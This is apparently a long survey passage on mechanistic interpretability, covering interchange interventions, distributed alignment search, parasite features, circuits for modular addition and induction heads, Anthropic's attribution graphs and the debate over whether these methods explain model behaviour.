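The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses the high-level model to predict the network's output. She runs the adding network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. She then repeats the (1, 2, 3) run, but replaces the activation that supposedly holds S = a + b with its value from the (4, 5, 6) run. In the high-level model, this changes S to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

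If the output stays at 6, the activation makes no difference to the answer. But an output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so if the activation really held b + c, the network would output 1 + 11, which is also 12. Copying from a run on (4, 6, 9) separates most of the possibilities:

| What the copied activation holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
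|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| a and b, as two separate numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps with varied inputs and measure how often the network's output matches the prediction, a share called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If 940 swaps out of 1,000 come out as predicted, the hypothesis scores 94 per cent. The score means little without a baseline. When a task has only two possible answers, many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, so an activation that has no effect on the output can score around 50 per cent.

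Swaps of this kind can't distinguish a location that stores a + b from one that stores a and b separately. If the network keeps both numbers there and adds all three inputs at the end, the hypothesis about a + b will get a perfect score even though the network never computes a + b. To rule this out, the researcher has to look inside the location for a part that carries a alone. If such a part exists, copying it from (4, 6, 9) would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

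### Finding where a variable is

Because of superposition, neurons that represent a high-level variable usually represent other things too. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, which looks for directions in activation space that correspond to the variable, rather than individual neurons.

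Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations u and v, and the network stores a + b in the total u + v but uses the difference v − u for something else. In the (1, 2, 3) run, the activations are 0 and 3, so the total and difference are both 3. In the (4, 5, 6) run, they are 7 and 2, so the total is 9 and the difference is −5. To replace only the stored sum in the first run, the researcher combines the second run's total of 9 with the first run's difference of 3, which gives activations of 3 and 6. Both activations change, and neither matches its value in the second run. Geometrically, this is the same as rotating the space, swapping one coordinate and rotating back.

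To find the rotation, distributed alignment search starts with an arbitrary one, makes a swap, and compares the network's output with the answer that the high-level model predicts. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to make the predicted answer more likely, and repeats this for many pairs of inputs without changing the network's own parameters. The researcher then scores the rotation on pairs that the search did not use. In the original version, the researcher had to determine by hand how many directions a variable occupies. Wu and colleagues automated that step in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca.

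One early test used a task from animal psychology. The network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Some psychologists had argued that this requires reasoning with symbols and that neural networks would not generalise correctly. The natural high-level model compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and his colleagues could not match this model to any sets of neurons in a trained network, but it matched perfectly after they rotated the network's activation space.

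They also got a perfect match on lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "poodle" and "dog". But a further experiment showed that the supposed representation of this relation broke down into representations of the individual words, much like a and b stored side by side. The representation of sameness in the task with pairs did not break down in this way, so the perfect scores meant different things in the two tasks, and the scores alone did not reveal the difference.

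### Maps that can match anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, and a network might store a variable in a more complicated way that a rotation would miss. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it.

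Sutter and colleagues' proof assumes that (1) one could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts, (2) no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, (3) every output can be reached from every layer by some setting of its activations, (4) the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, and (5) the network solves the task. They argue that real language models come close to meeting the second and third assumptions.

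The result is easier to believe with an absurd hypothesis about the adding network, such as this one:

S = a − b

output = S + 2b + c

These rules add three numbers correctly. Copying S from (4, 6, 9) into (1, 2, 3) changes S to −2, so the output should be −2 + 4 + 3 = 5. Since the activations in a layer identify the input exactly, a complicated enough map can work like a code book with an entry for every pair of inputs. For this pair, it replaces the activations with ones that make the network output 5. This swap and every other swap succeed even though the network never does the subtraction, which is only in the code book.

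Philosophers met a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object runs almost any program if one can match physical states to the program's states however one likes. Searle's example was that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. A common reply was that the causes and effects inside the object must also match those in the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because it guarantees a causal match.

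Sutter and colleagues also trained complicated maps, themselves neural networks, to see whether the problem arises in practice. On the task with pairs of objects, the maps scored over 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random parameters.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". According to the high-level model, the network detects whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to pick the right one. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to complete such sentences correctly after about 3,000 training steps. The complicated maps gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training began. They also gave high scores on two smaller models that never learned the task.

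An untrained model has no method for working out who got the mango, so these scores must come from the map. Rotations gave more sensible results, with near-perfect scores only once the model was fully trained. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this into a principled argument for using rotations. A test that allows only simple maps may miss what the network does, while allowing complicated ones may credit the network with work done by the map.

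One hypothesis, that the network copies the first object and then does everything else in one step, scored only about 50 per cent with every map in the main experiments. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but the difficulty arose only with this hypothesis.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

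Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a different problem, which does not depend on complicated maps. They trained a small network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

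They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps of each. They found 159 matches with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

They then worked in the other direction. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed "exclusive or" without error. For each circuit, they listed every way of labelling its neurons with logical steps that fitted the activations, which gave about 536 labellings per circuit on average and 45,543 in all. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, because they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

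The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the typical number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the typical number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to do several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, but adding tasks beyond four did not clearly reduce them further. A search of part of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 circuits.

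These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one superfluous neuron count as two. Deleting the rest of a network also shows what a circuit can do by itself, which may not be what it does in the intact network. A network with spare capacity could contain several working circuits at once, much as GPT-2 Small has a backup for one of its attention heads. Several of the explanations would then be partly true, but a perfect score does not show whether this is the case.

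Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large language model. Its size should increase the number of explanations, but the huge variety of things it learns might reduce that number. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

### Simple maps and parasite features

An obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. This restriction is reasonable because each layer starts with weighted sums of activations, so later layers can easily use whatever earlier ones store along a direction. If extracting a variable takes a ten-layer neural network, the next layer probably doesn't use it.

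*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple maps can also mislead. Its opening thought experiment concerns a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added neuron registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. One can still find a direction that makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

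Suppose the extra neuron's value is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and +3 for "The woman next to the counter". A separate direction controls the verb. Its value is −1 for both sentences, which produces "is", and any positive value would produce "are". Suppose also that a map swaps the total of the two values and leaves their difference (verb minus gender) unchanged. The total is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman, and the man's difference is 2. After the woman's total is copied into the man's sentence, the total and the difference are both 2, so the gender value is 0, the verb value is 2, and the model outputs "are".

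Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term *parasite feature* for a feature that joins a direction that merely distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. They prove that a simple linear map can always create one if the inputs form tight enough groups along the distinguishing direction. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. They also found such a map in a real model, Pythia 1B, where it made the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

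No researcher would believe that result, so it does little harm. The other example is more worrying because most people would find its hypothesis natural. A person adding 27 and 64 adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, and it might use the same method. If so, copying "nothing to carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

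Earlier researchers had failed to find the carried 1 with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible map, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated directions, and the swaps then worked well. But when they moved activations in the plane of those two directions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. They compared this with verb agreement with singular and plural subjects, where the model does use the feature, and there a single direction both separated the cases and changed the model's answer.

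They then deleted the whole plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1. So the plane could control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without it. This is good evidence that the successful swaps did not reveal how Llama adds, but it isn't conclusive. Other components may have compensated for the deletion, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that Llama might still represent the carried 1 in a more complicated form.

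### Testing on new inputs

A map that only memorizes its training inputs should fail on new ones. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored low.

Geiger, Harding and Icard centre their reply on this. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the map between the two is very contrived, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what the network will do with new inputs and after further training, as well as understand the behaviour they have already tested. An account will help with this only if it refers to things the network itself uses.

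They cite a study by Jing Huang and colleagues as an example. A language model has to decide whether a price lies between two others, and the researchers vary irrelevant details, such as whether prices are in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. High-level variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict when the model would answer these variants correctly, including cases where other methods failed. This is more impressive than a high score for swaps, because it concerns what the model does when nobody is interfering with it.

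The test has to use inputs that differ in a way the map could not have exploited, such as different names, currencies or sentence structures. Fresh examples of the same kind are not enough, because the parasite features and many of the complicated maps did well on them.

Another safeguard is to run the same search where it ought to fail, for instance on an untrained copy of the network or with a nonsensical hypothesis such as the one about gender and verbs. If these searches also score 90 per cent, then a score of 95 per cent is very little evidence for the serious hypothesis.

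Researchers can also check whether a swap leaves the network in a state that real inputs produce. Satchel Grant and colleagues warn in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that swaps can create activations that never occur naturally. Some of these are harmless, but others make the network behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally works. This check won't catch every parasite feature, because a swap may create activations that the model normally produces for other inputs.

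### When several explanations are acceptable

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. The two theories seem to refer to different basic quantities, but they make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the level of detail fixed, so their explanations compete, whereas an anatomist and a cell biologist can both be right about the liver because they ask different questions. Any of the explanations for the "exclusive or" network is good enough for predicting its outputs, because all of them are right about every input. But someone who wants to change the network needs to know where the computation happens. If engineers try to remove a dangerous skill from a language model by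 deleting one of several circuits that can each provide it, the skill may survive.

Explanations that agree on every input tested so far may also disagree on the next one. Researchers can then choose inputs or interventions for which the explanations make different predictions, as with the swap from (4, 6, 9) in the adding network. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less, and in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues it did not narrow the candidates to one.

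### What the test changes about the war comparison

One could in principle apply the same test to the Second World War. Suppose a historian explains the Allied victory by the number of aircraft, ships and tanks each side could produce. To test this with a swap, she would replace the factories of 1942 with those from a history in which the Allies produced half as much, leave the alliances, generals and weather as they were, and see who won. She can't carry out this experiment. Physicists can heat a gas, but outside a computer simulation they can't set the speed of each molecule. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues conclude that claims about a neural network's structure can face the strictest experimental tests, because researchers have exact access to the network.

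The comparison with the war is weak in one important respect, because researchers can change a network's activations to find out whether a high-level explanation is true of the network. A list of these low-level details may explain nothing by itself, but they can be evidence for an explanation that need not mention them.

But the test can begin only when someone has proposed a high-level account. Nothing in the adding network's parameters is labeled "a + b", and a researcher has to think of that sum before using distributed alignment search to look for it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. By the same standard, a complete particle history of the war is a perfect abstraction of the war. Causal abstraction can show that a description is accurate,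 but an accurate description can still omit the concepts people need, which was the critics' most serious complaint about explaining the war with particles.

Some researchers are trying to automate the search for a high-level hypothesis. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes distributed alignment search, which starts from a given high-level model, from methods that search for the model itself, including one by Saulus and colleagues (2026). If these methods worked on large language models, researchers would depend less on guessing the right hypothesis, but they would still have to work out what the variables meant.

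The hypothesis also has to make definite predictions. This is easy for addition, where it can predict a specific number, such as 12, after a swap. It is much harder to say exactly what a model should write if one copies "intends to mislead the user" from one conversation into another. Failed swaps are also difficult to interpret. When rotations did not find the carried 1 in Llama, this could have meant that Llama doesn't carry, or that it carries in a way that rotations can't detect.

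It is fairly clear what would count as strong evidence for a single claim about a single network. Researchers would fix the high-level model and the kind of map before searching. The swaps would succeed on inputs of a different kind from those used in the search, including some for which rival accounts predict different results. The same search would fail on an untrained copy of the network. Deleting the location would damage the ability in question, after allowing for backups, and the account would correctly predict some behaviour nobody had yet observed. Carrying a 1 is about as simple a step as anyone could hope to find in a language model, but the supposed carry feature in Llama fails the deletion test.

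The wider dispute is about behaviour such as refusing a request or deceiving a user. If high-level accounts of this behaviour passed such tests in large models, the critics could no longer say that studying a network's insides leaves out the facts people care about. If good hypotheses kept failing with every reasonable kind of map, that would support Dennett's suggestion that a rule can describe behaviour accurately without matching any single structure inside the network.

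## How far explanations built from circuits have reached

The most thoroughly explained neural network may be a small one for modular addition, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost everything it does. But it has only about 230,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has more than 700,000 times as many. Researchers have since looked for circuits in much larger networks that do much messier tasks, and the larger the network, the less of its behaviour their explanations have generally covered.

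### Adding on a circle

The network is a single-layer transformer. It takes two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

Its first step is to turn each number into an angle, as on a clock face. At "frequency" k, each step from one number to the next turns the hand by w = 360k/113 degrees, and the network stores the sine and cosine of the resulting angle. It then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

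cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives each candidate answer c its score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, which is when a + b − c is 0 or 113.

A single frequency would leave the network prone to mistakes, so it uses five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Suppose it adds 50 and 80, which makes 130 and leaves a remainder of 17. At k = 14, each step turns the hand by 44.6 degrees, so eight steps make almost one full turn. The wrong answer 25 is eight steps from 17, so it scores 0.998. But at k = 35, eight steps take the hand almost to the opposite side of the circle, and 25 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer 17 gets a total of 5, while 25 gets about 1.4.

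Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation and measuring the network's *loss*, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. This is unusually strong evidence for the account, because the parts it proposes were both necessary and very nearly sufficient.

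Nanda and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to time the steps behind *grokking*, the network's sudden improvement on sums it had not seen. Throughout training, they tested the network with only the five frequencies and then without them. The frequencies played no part in the first 1,400 passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000 passes, the network relied on them increasingly, even for sums it had memorised. Test accuracy rose sharply only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

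However, Nanda and colleagues could track this change only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) used an explanation in terms of circuits to predict a surprising fact about the whole network. Memorising takes larger parameters the more examples there are, whereas the trigonometric method needs parameters of about the same size for any number of examples. Weight decay should therefore favour memorising when there are few examples. A network that has learned the general method should then lose it if training continues on a small enough set, and experiments confirmed this.

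### The same sums by different methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to add angles as Nanda's network did, which is the Clock method. Those whose attention was fixed, so that it could not vary with the input, instead used the Pizza method, which works from the point halfway between the two numbers. This is probably because the Clock method has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes easy. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute.

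Zhong and colleagues used the Pizza method's uneven confidence to distinguish it from the Clock method. Under the Pizza method, the correct answer's score should be multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. When they reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with only one circle and 91 per cent with three. When the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of their attention, the networks switched abruptly between methods, and some learned neither.

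This is a less trivial case of multiple realization than swapping two neurons. All these networks add modulo 59, but no single circuit explains how they all do it.

There may also be a useful description between these two levels. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's analysis to other mathematical operations and found that networks draw on a common family of solutions, but which ones a network learns varies between training runs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different methods networks use for modular addition are all versions of one abstract algorithm. If that is right, the networks share an algorithm as well as their answers, but researchers can't find it by describing one network's neurons.

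### Induction heads and learning from context

Nanda's network does only modular addition. Researchers have used induction heads more ambitiously, to explain a general ability of language models.

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally", the earlier head records in the activations at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". When "Aunt" comes up again, the induction head can use this to find "Sally" and raise its score as the next word. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training.

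Language models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. This improvement is one meaning of *in-context learning*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. They proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar words rather than identical ones, might account for most of the improvement.

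"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and deleted attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later. In small models, deleting the heads removed much of the capacity for in-context learning.

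Olsson and colleagues rated their causal evidence as strong for small attention-only models, but for large models they had mainly correlations. Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because something else in training produces both.

Later deletion experiments support part of the hypothesis. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models artificial sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task. Deleting the same number of other heads made little difference.

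But in-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples, such as giving the opposite of each word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes this mainly to "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. These tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads, and few heads are both. Induction heads are therefore a good explanation of how models continue repeated patterns, but probably not of how large models learn new tasks from examples.

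Researchers have made more progress on why induction heads form when they do. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves its parameters in only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Nanda and colleagues had no comparable rule for their jump. Nobody has shown, however, that training a full-sized language model is this orderly.

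### Multiple choice in a model with 70 billion parameters

In 2023 it was unclear whether researchers could find circuits in a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues looked for them in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, such as one about when Marx thought religion would disappear.

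To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the correct option and then give its letter. A smaller Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. It scored 32 per cent when the researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each option. Apparently it could identify some correct answers but couldn't match them to their letters. The large model chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time.

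Lieberum and colleagues studied only the matching step. They found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 layers of neurons) that accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect on the correct letter's score. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another largely transferred the first question's answer. Some heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. The "correct letter" heads then use that information to find the matching letter and raise its score.

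The researchers guessed that these heads represent an option's place in the list, such as "third item", in which case the labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads seem to use both an option's position and something specific to the familiar letters. The researchers learned little from numbered options, because Chinchilla itself did badly on them.

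In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as a disappointment, saying that the work took months and that the explanation weakened when the format changed slightly. The second point is only partly right. Changing the letters did weaken the explanation, but changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made no real difference. A better criticism is that the study explains only the last step of answering, and not how Chinchilla arrives at the correct answer to a question about what Marx thought.

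### Attribution graphs

These studies mostly examined whole attention heads or layers, each of which can do several unrelated jobs. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

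The researchers first train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the output of the model's layers of neurons. It has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. For a particular prompt, they run the model and record which features are active. They add "error nodes" to cover whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and they keep the model's attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features:

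contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

These contributions form the arrows of an *attribution graph*, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of what the graph accounts for. Researchers then group related features by hand.

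The graph describes a substitute for the model, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the model itself. To test them, the researchers suppress or strengthen groups of features in Claude and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude reasons in two steps and also uses a memorised shortcut.

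A successful swap can be misleading, as the parasite features in Pythia and Llama show. The Dallas result is less vulnerable to that problem because the researchers labelled the features before the swap and did not search for a direction that would make it work. But they usually tried the swap at several layers and used the one where it had the most effect.

The other case surprised the researchers. Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and they expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the second line with "habit". In 25 other poems, they chose a word and activated its features at the line break, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended with that word. They found features for planned words in only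 about half the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the relevant features.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, since they had no fixed test for "satisfying". They chose their published examples from the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

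### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap is attention. The graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. For a text that mentions Aunt Sally and then says "Aunt" again, the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the induction head's search, which researchers already understood in small models. Ameisen and colleagues also gave Claude three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option, but did not show how the model determined that the option was correct, a step the Chinchilla study had also left out.

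Error nodes are another gap, since nobody can interpret them. In one example, Claude refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost everything active on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because something suppressed them, and these can matter too. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer that are on by default, and a familiar name switches them off. Explaining why Claude invents an answer requires knowing why those features were off.

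The graphs can also respond to changes differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Anthropic researchers worked on some of these problems later in 2025. In July they published a way to trace which features lead an attention head to attend to a particular word. In October Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents a running count of characters as a position along a curve in activation space. Attention heads then rotate this curve against another curve representing the line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full. The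 researchers used this account to design character strings that disrupted the model's count. They could have described the same process with many separate features, but the curve was a simpler description. This suggests that some of the complexity of attribution graphs comes from the choice of parts.

### Splitting up the parameters

*Parameter decomposition* starts from different parts altogether. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders look for patterns in activations and leave a remainder that they can't explain. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that researchers should instead divide the parameters themselves:

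W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

W is the network's full set of parameters, and each P is a component, a set of parameters with the same shape as W. The components must add up to W, each must be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. A computer finds the components that best meet these conditions.

They tested this on the small network that compresses five features into two numbers. Its parameters form a table with two rows and five columns. The method recovered five components, each containing essentially one column and handling one feature, so it separated the features despite superposition. It was slow and sensitive to its settings, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) improved on both. The newer method removes random amounts of the components that an input supposedly doesn't need and checks that the output stays the same.

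The components are pieces of the actual network, which is an advantage over attribution graphs, which rely on a substitute model. But most successes so far are in toy networks where researchers already knew the right answer. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) recovered a known induction circuit in a toy model and found components for ideas such as "golf" in GPT-2 Small, but these results are far from explaining how even GPT-2 Small writes a sentence.

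### Methods that disappointed

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that researchers have seen such promising starts before, and that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They list methods to support this.

The oldest method, *feature visualization*, dates from 2015 and generates the picture that most strongly activates a neuron in an image classifier. Some pictures clearly show a feature such as whiskers, but many are abstract, and neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether the pictures help people predict which of two photographs will activate a neuron more. People who saw generated pictures were right 82 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The simpler method of showing people ordinary photographs that activated the neuron worked better, at 92 per cent.

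*Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some of these methods produce nearly the same map for a network with random parameters as for the trained network. Such a map can't reveal what the network has learned. Other saliency methods passed the test, so the result doesn't discredit saliency maps in general.

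The third case is the "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a Google language model. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a given neuron shared a clear theme, but the theme changed when they used sentences from a different source. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list the Chinchilla study and sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results.

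One answer is that the list includes saliency maps, which are not mechanistic interpretability in Olah's original sense because they don't describe the steps inside a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott also don't discuss attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published about two months before their article.

The failure to explain networks through single neurons led researchers to methods that look for features across many neurons. That failure is what one would expect if networks store features in superposition. Lindsey and colleagues likewise call attribution graphs a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term choice. They compare these tools to a microscope that should be judged by what it reveals. By that standard, the finding that the model plans its rhymes counts in the tools' favour, since the researchers had expected to find something else.

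But the newer methods still have the old problems. Researchers still label features largely by reading the texts that activate them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude, they could check their labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes. They had labelled one feature as "the answer ends in 5", but it detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They point out that the errors must be worse for something like the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case. Critics therefore have good reason to distrust a label that nobody has checked on different data, though they are wrong to say that this research has found nothing about how models work.

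### From single circuits to general behaviour

Most of these results explain one answer or one narrow skill. To explain a general behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, researchers would need to show that circuits keep their functions in new settings and combine in predictable ways.

Some small-scale evidence supports this. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is one of several that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One set of features computes that the answer ends in 5 while another estimates that it is about 92, and together they give 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year. Counting the volumes from 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature does the same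 job there.

Researchers also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately change the operation from antonym to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", and the language. Features taken from English prompts worked in all three languages, although the synonym features took effect only at about six times their normal strength.

A stronger test would combine parts researchers have studied separately. They would use the circuits for opposites, Chinese and two-step recall to predict what Claude does with a question that needs all three, and what happens when they change two parts at once. They would have to make these predictions beforehand, for prompts chosen at random rather than for the quarter that gives clear graphs. The new prompts should also differ in form from the old ones, given the failure with random letters in Chinchilla.

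Researchers already have a rough starting point for explaining refusals. Claude has features for harmful requests in general, which receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. If the circuits explain the behaviour, someone who knows these connections should be able to predict which unfamiliar requests Claude will refuse, including disguised ones like the request for malware. She should also do better than someone who has seen many of Claude's refusals but doesn't know how Claude works inside. Without that comparison, a high score might only show that refusals are easy to predict. If her predictions got worse as she combined more circuits, just as the differences between Claude and its substitute grow from layer to layer, the circuits would accurately describe small parts of Claude without explaining the whole.

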